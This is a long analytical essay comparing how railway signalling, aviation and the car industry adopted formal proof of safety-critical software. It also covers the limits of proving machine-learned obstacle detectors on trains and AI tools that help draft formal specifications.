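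Railway signalling and aviation are closer when it comes to accepting proof in place of tests. The railway did so first. Matra had skipped unit tests on Line 14 by 1998, and Airbus started replacing tests with proof in 2002 at the earliest. Aviation now has the more detailed rules. Airbus has published the share of functions proved in three products, while Siemens has said it uses B for all its critical software. Neither industry has a figure for the proportion of tests that proof has replaced.

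Outside Airbus, the aviation evidence is thinner. From 2004, Dassault, which makes Falcon business jets, experimented with proving that its flight-control software could handle abnormal inputs. The programs averaged about 50,000 lines, with a few hundred properties to prove. Moy and Ledinot introduce this as a replacement for tests, but later explain that Dassault had always done the check by manual analysis. Preparing the proof took an expert about a month, and each later release saved about a month of work, so the method saved time overall only if the company repeated it. According to *Software is infrastructure*, Collins Aerospace used model checking to automate reviews and generate tests for flight controls and crew alerts, which is useful but does not replace tests with proof.

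Published estimates of savings are also uncertain. *Software is infrastructure* cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30 to 50 per cent, and notes that Airbus has released no financial estimates. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues had no definite measurements, but expected a 50 per cent productivity gain in design and unit verification, which fell short of their target of cutting those costs by 75 per cent. RATP's savings estimate covers different tasks, so it cannot be compared with these figures.

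Aviation probably has a larger share of its safety code covered by sound analysis than railway signalling does, but no figures exist to confirm this. Airbus can run Astrée on complete control programs. Few respondents to Basile and colleagues' railway survey had used formal methods to analyse source code, but that understates the railway's position, because a supplier that builds a program in B also proves it free of many of the errors such analysis detects. For aircraft, the share cannot be calculated because nobody has published how much of the software is safety-critical. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) puts the A380's avionics at more than 100 million lines of code. A program of 500,000 lines would be less than half of 1 per cent of that, but it might be a large part of the software that can cause a crash.

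### What changes when the vehicle cannot stop

Engineers at Airbus commonly prove software, even though an aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping, as a train can. Proof therefore does not require a safe state, though having one may affect what engineers choose to prove.

A train protection program could meet its main safety requirement by keeping the brakes on permanently, but an aircraft's control program has no similarly simple way to be safe. If the pilot commands 10 degrees, an output of 0 may be as dangerous as 20. Engineers therefore have to specify the required output, within some tolerance, for every situation. This specification is much longer than a limit on movement, and it is harder to write for a whole program than for a function with a few inputs.

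Run-time errors are also more serious in an aircraft because it has no safe state in flight. If a train's computer divides by zero and halts, the train brakes and passengers are delayed. When a flight-control computer halts, another has to take over, and it may halt for the same reason if it runs the same program on the same inputs. Airbus therefore has more to gain than a signalling supplier from proving that a program never crashes or misses a deadline.

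But the same pattern could have other causes. General Electric used abstract interpretation on train protection software, even though its trains could stop. SACEM's first proofs also covered one procedure at a time, because the engineers were working with a conventional program. Airbus similarly began by fitting proof into an existing process for C code, and DO-178 divides verification into levels that suit small units. Aircraft programs also use floating-point arithmetic, where any calculation may introduce a small rounding error, while the B programs that Lecomte and colleagues describe use whole numbers and yes-or-no values.

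When Airbus redesigned its process for new products, it could have changed the form of its proofs, but it formalised the low-level requirements and kept proving functions one at a time, so habit alone does not explain the choice. Two explanations fit equally well. A complete specification may be harder to write for an aircraft than for a train, or Airbus may have kept to what the authorities had already accepted. Finding a signalling supplier that proved only individual functions, or an aircraft maker that built a whole program by proof, would help to tell these explanations apart.

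The conditions behind the other explanations also hold in aviation. Few companies make large aircraft, their products last for decades, and strong assessors examine the software. Yet Airbus did not build its programs by proof, which suggests that these conditions together are not enough to make a company do so. They may still have helped Airbus adopt unit proof. Moy and Ledinot attribute much of the saving to easier maintenance, since engineers can repeat a proof automatically after a change, and this matters most for software with a long life. But Dassault, another aircraft maker under the same standard, was still describing its work as experimental in 2013.

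The assessors made proof attractive to Airbus by requiring so much other verification, although they did not ask for proof and their standard at first hardly provided for it. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, and engineers have to repeat much of this work when the code changes. Nokia faced no comparable obligation for its phones, so proof could replace less verification work there. Strict assessors can therefore encourage proof without expecting it, provided they accept it in place of expensive verification.

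Customer demand explains little here. Neither Souyris and colleagues nor Moy and Ledinot mention an airline that asked for proof, and Airbus engineers give cost and the growing complexity of the software as their motives. This counts against the claim that suppliers adopt proof only when an operator insists. But Airbus was unusual in designing the aircraft and writing much of the critical software itself, so it could adopt proof without persuading a supplier or changing a contract, as RATP had to do in Paris.

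The closed-domain explanation is more convincing if it applies to the part that engineers prove rather than to the whole environment. Weather and pilots make flight an open domain, but a function that limits a command to 30 degrees has a fixed set of inputs. Airbus could prove such functions correct without describing the weather, but proving that the whole aircraft stays safe would require describing both the weather and the pilots.

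### The best case on each side

The case that railway signalling leads rests first on Line 14, which opened before Airbus introduced unit proof, and on the dozens of lines that followed it. Proof in signalling has also gone beyond the code to cover the safety of whole interlockings and, in New York, of a whole signalling system. At Airbus, the high-level requirements remained informal, and engineers checked them by testing. Moy and Ledinot say that the errors found in aircraft software after it enters service tend to be in the requirements, which proof of individual functions does not address.

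The case that signalling does not lead rests on ordinary practice. Since 2020 at the latest, every new avionics program that Airbus develops itself has had to go through a process that includes proof, run-time error analysis and a proven compiler. An international standard sets out how any other aircraft supplier can earn credit for the same steps. Signalling has no equivalent rule, and three of the four suppliers in the Paris renewal wrote their software without B. Aircraft software also has a good safety record that owes little to proof. Moy and Ledinot report that no fatality resulted from software that failed to implement its requirements between the introduction of DO-178B in 1992 and the time they wrote in 2013. The industry therefore had less need to build whole programs by proof, and the fact that it didn't is weak evidence that it was behind.

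Railway signalling therefore clearly leads in applying formal methods to whole programs and whole-system safety properties. Its lead in replacing tests is doubtful, and it probably has no lead in sound analysis of code. This comparison also relies on the best-documented companies. Airbus may be as unrepresentative of aviation as RATP's suppliers are of signalling, and nobody has surveyed a random sample of both industries using the same questions.

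## Car software under ISO 26262: why proof stayed marginal

The truck and bus maker Scania tried formal methods for eight years and reported in 2018 that it had failed to introduce them on a larger scale, although the vehicle industry has good reasons to use them. One program can run in millions of vehicles, so the cost of proving it would be small per vehicle, and a mistake in braking or steering software can kill. The industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, also recommends formal methods.

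### A grade below semi-formal methods

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. In *How to Stay Out of the News with ISO26262-Compliant Verification*, Battikha and Smith show that engineers derive the level from three judgements: how badly the hazard could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could injure them, and how well the driver could avoid the harm. Only a hazard in the worst class on all three reaches D. The same hazard would drop to C if drivers could normally avoid the harm, so the standard treats the driver as a safeguard, whereas Line 14 has no driver. The safety requirements then inherit the level of the hazard they address, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017).

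The software part of the standard, ISO (2018), rates techniques for each level.

| Technique | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal notation for software design | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal notation for software design | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Semi-formal verification of software units | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
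| Formal verification of the architecture and of units | No view | No view | Recommended | Recommended |
| Tests of units against their requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

These techniques are alternatives. A company has to choose a suitable combination and should prefer those with higher ratings. For the most dangerous functions, the standard therefore ranks semi-formal methods above formal ones. It lists Simulink and Stateflow as semi-formal notations, so a company working as General Electric did in Florence already follows the stronger recommendation. EN 50128, by contrast, highly recommends formal methods at its top two levels.

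People in the industry sometimes overstate how strongly ISO 26262 recommends formal verification. *Model Checking AUTOSAR Components with CBMC* (Durand, Fazekas and colleagues, 2021) describes it as highly recommended for the most critical components, one grade above its rating in the standard's tables.

The recommendation is also narrow. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) notes that the standard considers formal methods only for software architecture and software units, so it doesn't encourage developers to prove a whole system safe, as was done for New York's subway. Its rules on unit verification also don't specify which tests a proof can replace, whereas DO-333 does so for aircraft. Developers still have to measure how much of the code their tests have run. They may justify gaps by other methods, which could include proof, but they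 have to make that argument themselves.

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO's entry for Part 8, on supporting processes, lists a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition, starting on 14 October 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the new edition would not appear before 2027, which fits that schedule. The draft of Part 8 exempts systems already in production or development.

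### Eight years of trials at Scania

*Formal Verification in Automotive Industry*, by Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues, describes six studies on Scania's safety-critical software. The people who did the work had some experience of formal methods but were not experts, and researchers helped them. Much of the work consisted of master's theses lasting several months.

| What they examined | Method | Result |
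|---|---|---|
| Steering module | Proof of C code with the tool VCC | 10 of 27 requirements proved |
| Torque-loss module | Proof of C code with VCC | Chosen property not proved |
| Clutch monitor | Proof of C code | Outcome not stated |
| Fuel-level display | Model checking with Simulink Design Verifier and Uppaal | 7 requirements checked with the first tool, fewer with the second |
| Steering software | Automatically generated tests | 8 of 10 planted errors found, against 7 for the existing tests |
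| Steering requirements | Logical check from the vehicle's safety goal down to the module | Each level checked, after great difficulty in writing the requirements |

The steering module controls a truck's backup power steering. One of its requirements is that the electric motor must run when the backup circuit is steering and the parking brake is off. As at Airbus, engineers wrote preconditions and postconditions for each C function and used a tool to try to prove them. Of the 27 requirements, 14 concerned only this module and defined its outputs purely in terms of its inputs. The team proved ten of those and ran out of time for the other four. The proofs took less than three minutes of computer time, but slides published by the Frama-C project, whose tool is a rival to VCC, report about 700 lines of annotation for about 1,400 lines of code.

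The team tried to reduce this work by merging the module's internal functions, so that each one didn't need its own conditions. Some proofs then ran for hours without finishing. On the torque-loss module, VCC could not handle floating-point numbers, which are common in Scania's code, and the specification was too vague to define exactly what the module should do.

Engineers found Simulink Design Verifier easier to use than Uppaal because they could write requirements as the block diagrams they already used. But it took nearly four minutes to check some requirements on a simple fuel gauge, which raised doubts about whether it could handle larger systems. Uppaal was faster, but the engineers had to rebuild the gauge as a different kind of model and convert its decimals to whole numbers.

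The requirements were a bigger obstacle than performance. In every study, the requirements documents were so ambiguous that the team had to read the code, or the model behind it, to interpret them. For example, a requirement might apply "when the vehicle is moving", and the code might count anything above 3 km/h as moving. If an engineer copies the 3 km/h into the formal requirement, the proof will show only that the code uses that threshold, not that the threshold is right. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may have this problem.

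A 2024 follow-up by Ung, Lidström and colleagues, *Post-Hoc Formal Verification of Automotive Software with Informal Requirements*, set out to verify the steering module against all 32 requirements in its current document, using Frama-C. Five concerned other software, and the team proved that the code met 21 of the remaining 27. The other six all involved real time, and the team concluded from reading the code that it did not satisfy them. But discussions with Scania's engineers and test results suggested that the code was right and the requirements were wrong. No test had ever failed, so the tests must have matched the code, although the engineers were supposed to derive them from the requirements.

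After several hundred person-hours, Ung and colleagues still could not conclude that the module was correct, partly because nobody had verified the library functions it calls or shown that the requirements were complete. They judged the proof tool useful enough for industrial code, but left open whether it was worth the cost.

RATP says its PERF proofs revealed unsafe software, but the steering proof mainly revealed bad documents. Finding these is useful, and Nyberg and colleagues argue that the discipline would benefit a company even if it never proved anything. But these benefits are less persuasive to a manager who wants to know whether the trucks are safe.

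### Peugeot, Ford and the chip makers

Scania makes heavy vehicles, so its experience may not be typical of car makers. The evidence from car companies is thinner but similar.

Lecomte and colleagues used Event-B at Peugeot to describe systems, with the aim of improving fault diagnosis. They did not refine the models towards code, because the systems were too complex and the models would have become too large for people to handle. They used the models to find ambiguities in technical documents and to animate the specification, and made little attempt to prove correct behaviour. ClearSy maintained a tool for this approach until 2012 and later abandoned the approach. The objections ClearSy heard in various industries included that companies did not want to change their development cycle and did not recruit people with doctorates.

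Peugeot's parent company, PSA, was still experimenting years later. *Formal verification of automotive embedded software* (Todorov, Boulanger and Taha, 2018) reports trials of abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive proof. (This Boulanger is not the railway assessor.) *Proving properties of Discrete-Valued Functions using Deductive Proof* (Todorov, Taha and colleagues, 2019) applies proof to a square-root function, which is far simpler than a braking system.

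*Verifying Automotive C Code using Modern Software Model Checkers* (Westhofen, 2019) tested academic tools on two programs supplied by Ford. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (Westhofen, Berger and Katoen) found that open-source tools covered at most 20 per cent of the requirements, which it attributes partly to the heavy use of floating-point numbers. A British project had better results with electric vehicle systems. *PICASSOS* (2017) reports that a formal process found errors that a standard one had missed, without much extra development time.

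At the supplier Bosch, most participants in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) were positive about formal verification. One said that the analysis tools Astrée and Polyspace find more than a simpler tool, QA-C, but that many projects use QA-C because it requires no knowledge of formal methods. Huisman and colleagues say that some car suppliers formally verify parts of their software, though ISO 26262 does not require it.

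Car chips are an exception. Mutschler, in *Formal Verification Becoming Critical To Auto Security, Safety*, quotes a marketing manager at OneSpin as saying that makers of car chips routinely prove critical functions and automate the work across many versions of a product. OneSpin sells formal tools, so he had an interest in saying this, but the claim fits the chip industry's wider use of model checking. If it is true, something about the software has held proof back, because the chips go into the same cars and sell in the same large numbers.

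### Why millions of vehicles do not settle the matter

Proof adds little to the cost of each vehicle. If the steering proof took 300 hours at an assumed €100 an hour, it cost €30,000, or 30 cents for each of 100,000 trucks. Even if engineers changed the module every week and each change needed another 30 hours of proof, the first year's total would be 1,860 hours, or €1.86 a truck. A truck contains many such modules, but a maker of a million cars would pay a tenth as much per vehicle for each one.

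High volume spreads the cost of testing in the same way, however. If testing the module costs €20,000, proof costs €10,000 more whether the company sells a thousand vehicles or a million. Volume favours proof only because proof catches errors that tests miss, and each of those errors would go out in every vehicle. Proof would recover its extra cost by preventing 10 cents' worth of damage and repairs per truck across 100,000 trucks, or one cent's worth per car across a million cars.

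That threshold is so low that a car maker should pay for proof if it expects to find even a few errors that would otherwise reach the road. The trials gave mixed evidence on whether it would. *PICASSOS* found errors that had been missed, but the six mismatches in Scania's steering module seemed to be mistakes in the documentation. A manager who had seen only Scania's results could reasonably doubt that proof would prevent many faults in service.

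Companies also don't necessarily budget per vehicle. Nyberg and colleagues describe a cost-conscious development department that has to justify each new expense and persuade senior managers before it can recruit specialists. This would be easier if other vehicle makers were using proof, but there was no such trend. Each company therefore wants to see proof succeed before paying for the training and new procedures it needs to succeed. An initial cost of €30,000 may be trivial per truck but still more than anyone in the department has authority to spend on an untested method.

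### Changes, variants, suppliers and updates

Proof may also have stayed marginal because requirements change with every model year, so a proof soon goes out of date, but this is a conjecture, at least for Scania. Scania has no model years. It changes some parts of its vehicles, usually software, every week, but each update changes only a small part of the code. The obstacle Nyberg and colleagues list is old code, which was written before anybody thought of proving it and which the company would have to restructure first. They do not list frequent change as an obstacle.

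The evidence that variants cause trouble is better. Scania sells everything from city buses to mining trucks as configurations of a single product line, and just 20 yes-or-no options would allow more than a million combinations. Proof has an advantage over testing here because a tool can treat the options as inputs and cover every combination at once. Scania's research tool could check a requirement in every configuration to which it applied. But people first have to write requirements that are correct for all those configurations, and the studies had already shown that people struggled to write them for even one.

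The division of work between car makers and suppliers might also discourage proof, since no one company holds all the code. But in-house development is not enough. Scania writes far more of its own software than most vehicle makers and still made little progress, while Airbus, which also writes much of its own, succeeded. Suppliers may even have an advantage, because they have to follow AUTOSAR, a common software architecture for cars. Nyberg and colleagues think such shared structures would make formal requirements easier to write.

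Tight hardware budgets are a plausible explanation, but these studies contain no direct evidence for it. If generated code needs a processor that costs €5 more, the extra cost is €5,000 for 1,000 trains but €5 million for a million cars, which is more than the whole programme to develop Atelier B. General Electric could solve its speed problem with faster hardware partly because it made few units. But hardware costs can only deter companies from generating code in ways that make it slower. They don't deter companies from proving existing C code, as Scania did, because this leaves the program unchanged.

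Recalls and remote updates could reduce demand for proof by making mistakes cheaper to correct, although a correction may come too late to prevent a fatal crash. Scania can update its vehicles by radio at any time, whereas a chip maker cannot change a circuit after selling it. This difference might explain why proof is more common in car chips than in car software, but chips also have finite designs and better tools, which might explain it too. None of the car studies cites updates as a reason for doing without proof.

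### What cars do to the railway explanations

The difference between open roads and railways cannot explain what happened at Scania, because the steering module reads a limited set of signals, has no loops and runs every 10 milliseconds. The team could draw many of the module's requirements as a logic circuit, much like an interlocking. This supports the earlier finding that a closed domain makes proof feasible but does not ensure that anyone adopts it. Interlocking engineers also had principles inherited from relays, while Scania's engineers had to work out what their requirements meant. The road environment matters more for automated driving. Nyberg and colleagues expected such functions to increase the demand for proof, because testing might no longer be enough for the amount of critical software.

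On the fail-safe explanation, cars fall between trains and aircraft. A driver can usually pull over, but only if the steering and brakes keep working long enough. The backup steering therefore has to act when needed, and a program that always kept its motor off would be dangerous. Its requirements are more like an aircraft's than a train emergency brake's. Scania's team still proved most of these requirements, so something other than the lack of an easy safe state stopped it from going further.

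The car case weakens the argument from few suppliers more, because vehicles sell in far greater numbers than metro lines, yet proof stayed marginal, as it did in Nokia's phones. Concentration could still have mattered to Siemens and Alstom, which had proven models to reuse. A car maker with old code and vague requirements has no comparable models, even though its market is larger.

Long-lived assets similarly favour proof only if they were designed for it. Scania keeps much of its software for a long time, but its developers did not write it with proof in mind, so its age makes proof harder.

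No vehicle buyer in these studies demanded proof as RATP did in Paris. Scania's engineers proposed the trials themselves, mainly because safety requirements were rising for automated driving and platooning, in which trucks automatically follow one another closely. The absence of a demanding customer fits the view that operators drove adoption on the railway. The support is weak, though, because Airbus adopted proof without such a customer, and no large fleet owner has yet insisted on proof for its trucks, which would test the view.

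Outside scrutiny also seems lighter. Todorov and colleagues wrote in 2019 that car makers had for many years validated their embedded systems only by testing, and that authorities might in future require certification for driver assistance. Stricter approval could then encourage car makers to use proof even without requiring it, as it did at Airbus, but this is an inference from aviation.

The small effect of ISO 26262 shows that a recommendation can fail to persuade managers. It does not show that EN 50128 was equally ineffective in railways, because that standard makes a stronger recommendation. Nyberg and colleagues list the lack of a requirement among their obstacles, since a company needs some other reason to do more than the standard demands. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* reports that large European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal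 methods mandatory at SIL 4 in IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO developed its rules for cars. Nyberg and colleagues expect successful pilot projects to come first and a stricter standard to follow, as happened in railways and aviation.

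## Trains that see by machine learning: the same industry without the closed domain

A main-line train without a driver needs another way to detect a person, a car or a fallen tree on the track. Driverless metros such as Line 14 largely avoid the problem by keeping people off the track. On an open main line with level crossings, the train would have to detect obstacles using cameras and a program trained on example pictures.

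Trains that see by machine learning come close to an experiment on the closed-domain explanation. Their buyers, suppliers and safety assessors would largely be those that already deal with signalling. The trains should last about as long, and they can still stop. The main change is that almost anything can appear in front of the camera. If engineers could prove obstacle detection safe as they prove interlockings safe, the closed domain would matter less than it seems to.

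### A requirement that nobody can write over pixels

In an interlocking, "never two green signals" is a formula over two yes-or-no values that the program sets. "Never report a clear track when a person is on it" is just as short. It is also as one-sided as a braking requirement, because a detector that always reported an obstacle would satisfy it. But the detector receives only pixels, which are numbers for brightness and colour, and no value that means "person".

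The main obstacle to proving that a detector never misses a person is that engineers lack a formula that is true of exactly those pictures that show one. Anyone who could write that formula would already have a perfect detector. Some pictures don't even have a right answer, since a person in dark clothes at night can produce the same pixels as an empty track. The number of possible pictures is a lesser problem, because solvers already deal with interlockings that have too many states to list. A colour picture of only 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers, and with 256 levels for each there are about 10<sup>19,500</sup> possible pictures.

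Interlocking proofs have a similar gap, because they assume that track reported as clear really is clear. But in interlocking, separate fail-safe equipment gives a yes-or-no answer to that question before the program starts, whereas answering it is the whole task of a program that interprets camera images.

Machine learning alone does not cause the difficulty. ACAS Xu, a common test case for proof tools, consists of 45 small neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training) that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so researchers could write ten properties that the advice should have. Such properties are harder to write for a network that takes images as input, because a single pixel has no comparable meaning.

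Researchers have tried to get around this by adding a second network that draws the pictures. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test in which one network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and another estimates the distance from it. The property is then easy to state: if the chosen distance is about 20 metres, the estimate must be too. However, a proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw, and a real camera may take others.

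### What a proof about a network covers

More often, researchers start with a picture whose content they know and prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture close to it. A toy network with two neurons shows how. Let a picture have two pixels with brightness *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and replaces a negative result with zero:

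*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) = 1.0

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5) = 0.3

The network reports an obstacle if *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> is greater than zero. Here it is 0.7.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, *x*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and *x*<sub>2</sub> between 0.15 and 0.25. Then *h*<sub>1</sub> is at least 2 × 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.85, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0.65 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.4. The difference is at least 0.45, so no change within this limit can hide the obstacle.

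If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, which proves nothing, although the difference never actually falls below 0.1. The limit is too low because the calculation combines the smallest *h*<sub>1</sub>, which needs *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 0.4, with the largest *h*<sub>2</sub>, which needs *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 0.8. A tool can correct this by dividing the range into smaller pieces and repeating the calculation for each, but in a large network the number of pieces can grow beyond what any computer can handle.

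Developers of tools that verify neural networks compare them every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on networks with up to 138 million parameters (weights and other trained values).

| Test in 2026 | Size of the networks | What the tools had to check |
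|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Ten properties of the advice to the aircraft |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | An indoor object keeps its label when the camera moves very slightly |
| Yolo | A detector with a much smaller core than the original | At least one box in the picture still marks the same object |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | A picture keeps its label when between one and all of its 150,528 input values change |

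The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. That is impressive given that the organisers of several tests had removed the easy questions. Both years' reports still call neural network verification an open problem.

The changes these proofs cover are tiny compared with those a train would meet. One camera movement in MetaRoom, for example, is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a train at 90 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. Rain, dusk or a person crouching instead of standing changes the pixels far more. Each proof also starts from one labelled picture, so it cannot show that the network would recognise a different person.

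Even for small changes to a picture, the proof often fails. Ladner and colleagues tested networks trained specifically to make proof easier on a standard set of small pictures. The best of these networks for proof labelled 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66 per cent that the correct label would survive any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A railway could use such results to show that slight camera noise will not change the labels of most pictures, but not as its main argument that trains will stop for people.

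### What the railway has done instead

Germany's safe.trAIn project set out to build a safety argument for obstacle detection by machine learning on a driverless regional train. One of its papers, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), called the safety of driverless trains in complex situations on unrestricted track "still unsolved in general". Another, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), examines a track detector that marks each pixel of a camera picture as track or not track. The engineers list the known weaknesses of machine learning that matter for this detector, turn each into checkable requirements, and collect evidence that the detector meets them.

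This resembles an ordinary safety case more than a proof, and much depends on which requirements the engineers choose. If they require the detector to find 99 per cent of the track pixels, it could pass while missing the most distant visible track in every picture. That part might fill only 300 of the track's 50,000 pixels, so a detector that found all the rest would score 99.4 per cent. Yet a fast train takes so long to stop that its system must detect obstacles there.

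In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska calculated the risk for slow freight trains with no staff on board. Their design has three independent modules, each with two channels, and a voter that combines the results. They estimated statistically how often the image software would be wrong. They then used stochastic model checking, which calculates the probability of reaching a dangerous state instead of checking whether one exists. They concluded that the design deserved high confidence despite realistic errors in the machine-learned parts.

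That conclusion depends heavily on the modules failing independently. Suppose a train may proceed only if all three report a clear track, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three miss one obstacle in a billion. If fog blinds all three to one obstacle in 100,000, the risk is ten thousand times higher. A model checker will calculate the risk correctly under either assumption, but people have to find out which one is true.

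Testing alone could hardly demonstrate the low failure rates that signalling requires. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the tolerable rate of dangerous failures at SIL 4 as less than one in 100 million hours for each function. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a railway would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years for 1,000 trains running day and night. Retraining the neural network would change the program and weaken the evidence already collected.

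Comparing a computer vision system with human drivers looks easier. According to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025), a European Union regulation on safety assessment allows a simplified approval if the system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. But hardly anyone had published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji, who work for a research centre at Germany's Federal Railway Authority, published 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle, for different speeds, obstacle sizes, colour contrasts and train protection systems.

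This sets a much lower standard than SIL 4 in some situations, because drivers often cannot stop in time either. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 1,235 metres to stop. If the driver sees a person 300 metres ahead and brakes instantly, the train still reaches that point at about 139 km/h. A detector that performed as well as the driver might qualify for approval, but this would not prove that the train will not hit people.

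None of these sources reports that an authority has approved learned obstacle detection for driverless trains on an open main line. The Berlin light-rail system studied in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) was hypothetical, which limited how much its engineers could test. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds that deep-learning networks have no standard certification route and calls this a major barrier to using them in safety-critical parts of the railway. It attributes this to their unpredictable behaviour and the difficulty of interpreting them. A trained network usually gives the same answer for the same picture, so the harder problem is that nobody can predict which pictures it will get wrong.

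### Keeping the learned part under proven control

Engineers can limit the damage by letting a conventionally proven program override the learned one. Let *L* be the limit of movement that the train protection program calculates, and let *o* be the position the network gives for the nearest obstacle in the camera's view. If the train's limit is the smaller of the two, min(*L*, *o*), it can never exceed *L*. The existing proof that trains keep apart therefore remains valid even if the network is badly wrong.

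The arrangement does not protect a person the camera misses. In that case *o* is too large, the train runs up to *L*, and nothing else on the train detects the person. A proven program can supervise a learned one only where it has its own information about the danger. Signalling has such information about other trains and points, but not about people who walk onto the line. Extra sensors could supply some of the missing information, though they would also need a way to tell a person from a bush.

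A false alarm is safer than missing a person, but it makes the train brake unnecessarily. This happens if *o* is too small, and it happens more often with three modules that can each stop the train than with one. Operators may therefore want fewer false alarms, but tuning the detector to reduce them can make it miss more people.

### What the standards say about AI

EN 50716, the current European software standard, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning in its table of software architecture techniques. For software below SIL 1, the table has a dash, meaning the standard makes no recommendation for or against them. CENELEC (2026) plans to add guidance that acknowledges AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical, and to clarify that the table does not strictly apply to tools that support developers.

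In April 2026 CENELEC sent the draft amendment to its national members, including Norway's NEK, for comment by 26 June. The amendment explains how AI tools, including generative AI, might be used in software development and what problems they may cause, but it adds no technical requirements. It is scheduled for publication in April 2027.

The same standard still highly recommends formal methods for the most critical software. That recommendation alone cannot make proof feasible for learned obstacle detection, and the standard gives suppliers little help with proving what a camera sees.

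### Language models that draft specifications

Ter Beek and colleagues want engineers to use language models to turn written requirements into formal ones, explain counterexamples and suggest the additional facts a proof needs, with formal tools checking the output. They do not expect railways to put language models inside safety-critical components, because the models are too unpredictable. Prover Technology is already working on AI that guides a model checker's search for a proof, though it has a commercial interest in such tools.

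Some of these uses carry little risk. In the toy interlocking with two signals, a language model might suggest the missing statement that the points are locked whenever a signal is green. If the suggestion were false, the proof would fail and the engineers would lose some time.

A wrong requirement is more dangerous, because the proof can still succeed. Suppose a model translates "no two conflicting routes are ever set together" into formulas for every pair of conflicting routes at a station but leaves one pair out. The tool may prove all the remaining formulas while trains on the omitted routes are left unprotected from each other. Ter Beek and colleagues warn that users may trust such output because it looks convincing, and they want railway and formal methods experts to check it independently. People would therefore still do much of the hardest work, since requirements were already the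 main obstacle at Scania and in Siemens's first British trial.

AI can also write the proof tools. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, but some of its proofs could still be invalid, because the organisers can usually detect a false claim of proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues give as a long-term goal requiring tools to produce proofs that others can check. An assessor could then rely on a small checking program without trusting the AI that wrote the larger tool.

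### How much the closed domain explains

The experiment supports a narrow form of the closed-domain explanation fairly strongly. The industry that proves interlockings has so far argued for obstacle detection with statistics, lists of weaknesses and comparisons with drivers. Stopping the train is still an option, and the requirement is still short, so a fail-safe tradition evidently does not make proof possible unless the inputs have a clear meaning. Engineers can still use formal methods to calculate the combined risk of several detectors and to prove the software around the learned part.

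Learned programs arrived together with the open track, and two cases help to separate the effects of these changes. Researchers can state and check useful properties of a learned network when its inputs have physical meaning, as they did for ACAS Xu. Gleirscher and colleagues assessed conventional image processing statistically too, which suggests that the difficulty comes at least partly from the images and would remain if programmers wrote the detector by hand.

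The other conditions are less constant than they first appear. The safe.trAIn engineers plan for continuous development and repeated safety assessment, whereas a proven braking program may stay unchanged for decades. The available evidence comes mainly from research projects, so it does not show what suppliers would do under a contract. It includes no customer like the Paris operator, which demanded B on Line 14 and helped pay for the tools. Proof might be missing partly because no customer has asked for it.

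Learned obstacle detection is also young. Better solvers eventually made it possible to prove the interlockings of large stations, which an observer in 1990 could have thought would never happen. But better solvers would not supply a formula that defines a person on the track, which obstacle detection lacks. A fairer test would need an operator that offers to pay for proof of obstacle detection and several suppliers that try to deliver it. If all the suppliers failed while continuing to prove their interlockings, the open domain would be the most likely reason.

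## General-purpose AI: which of the railway's conditions could hold

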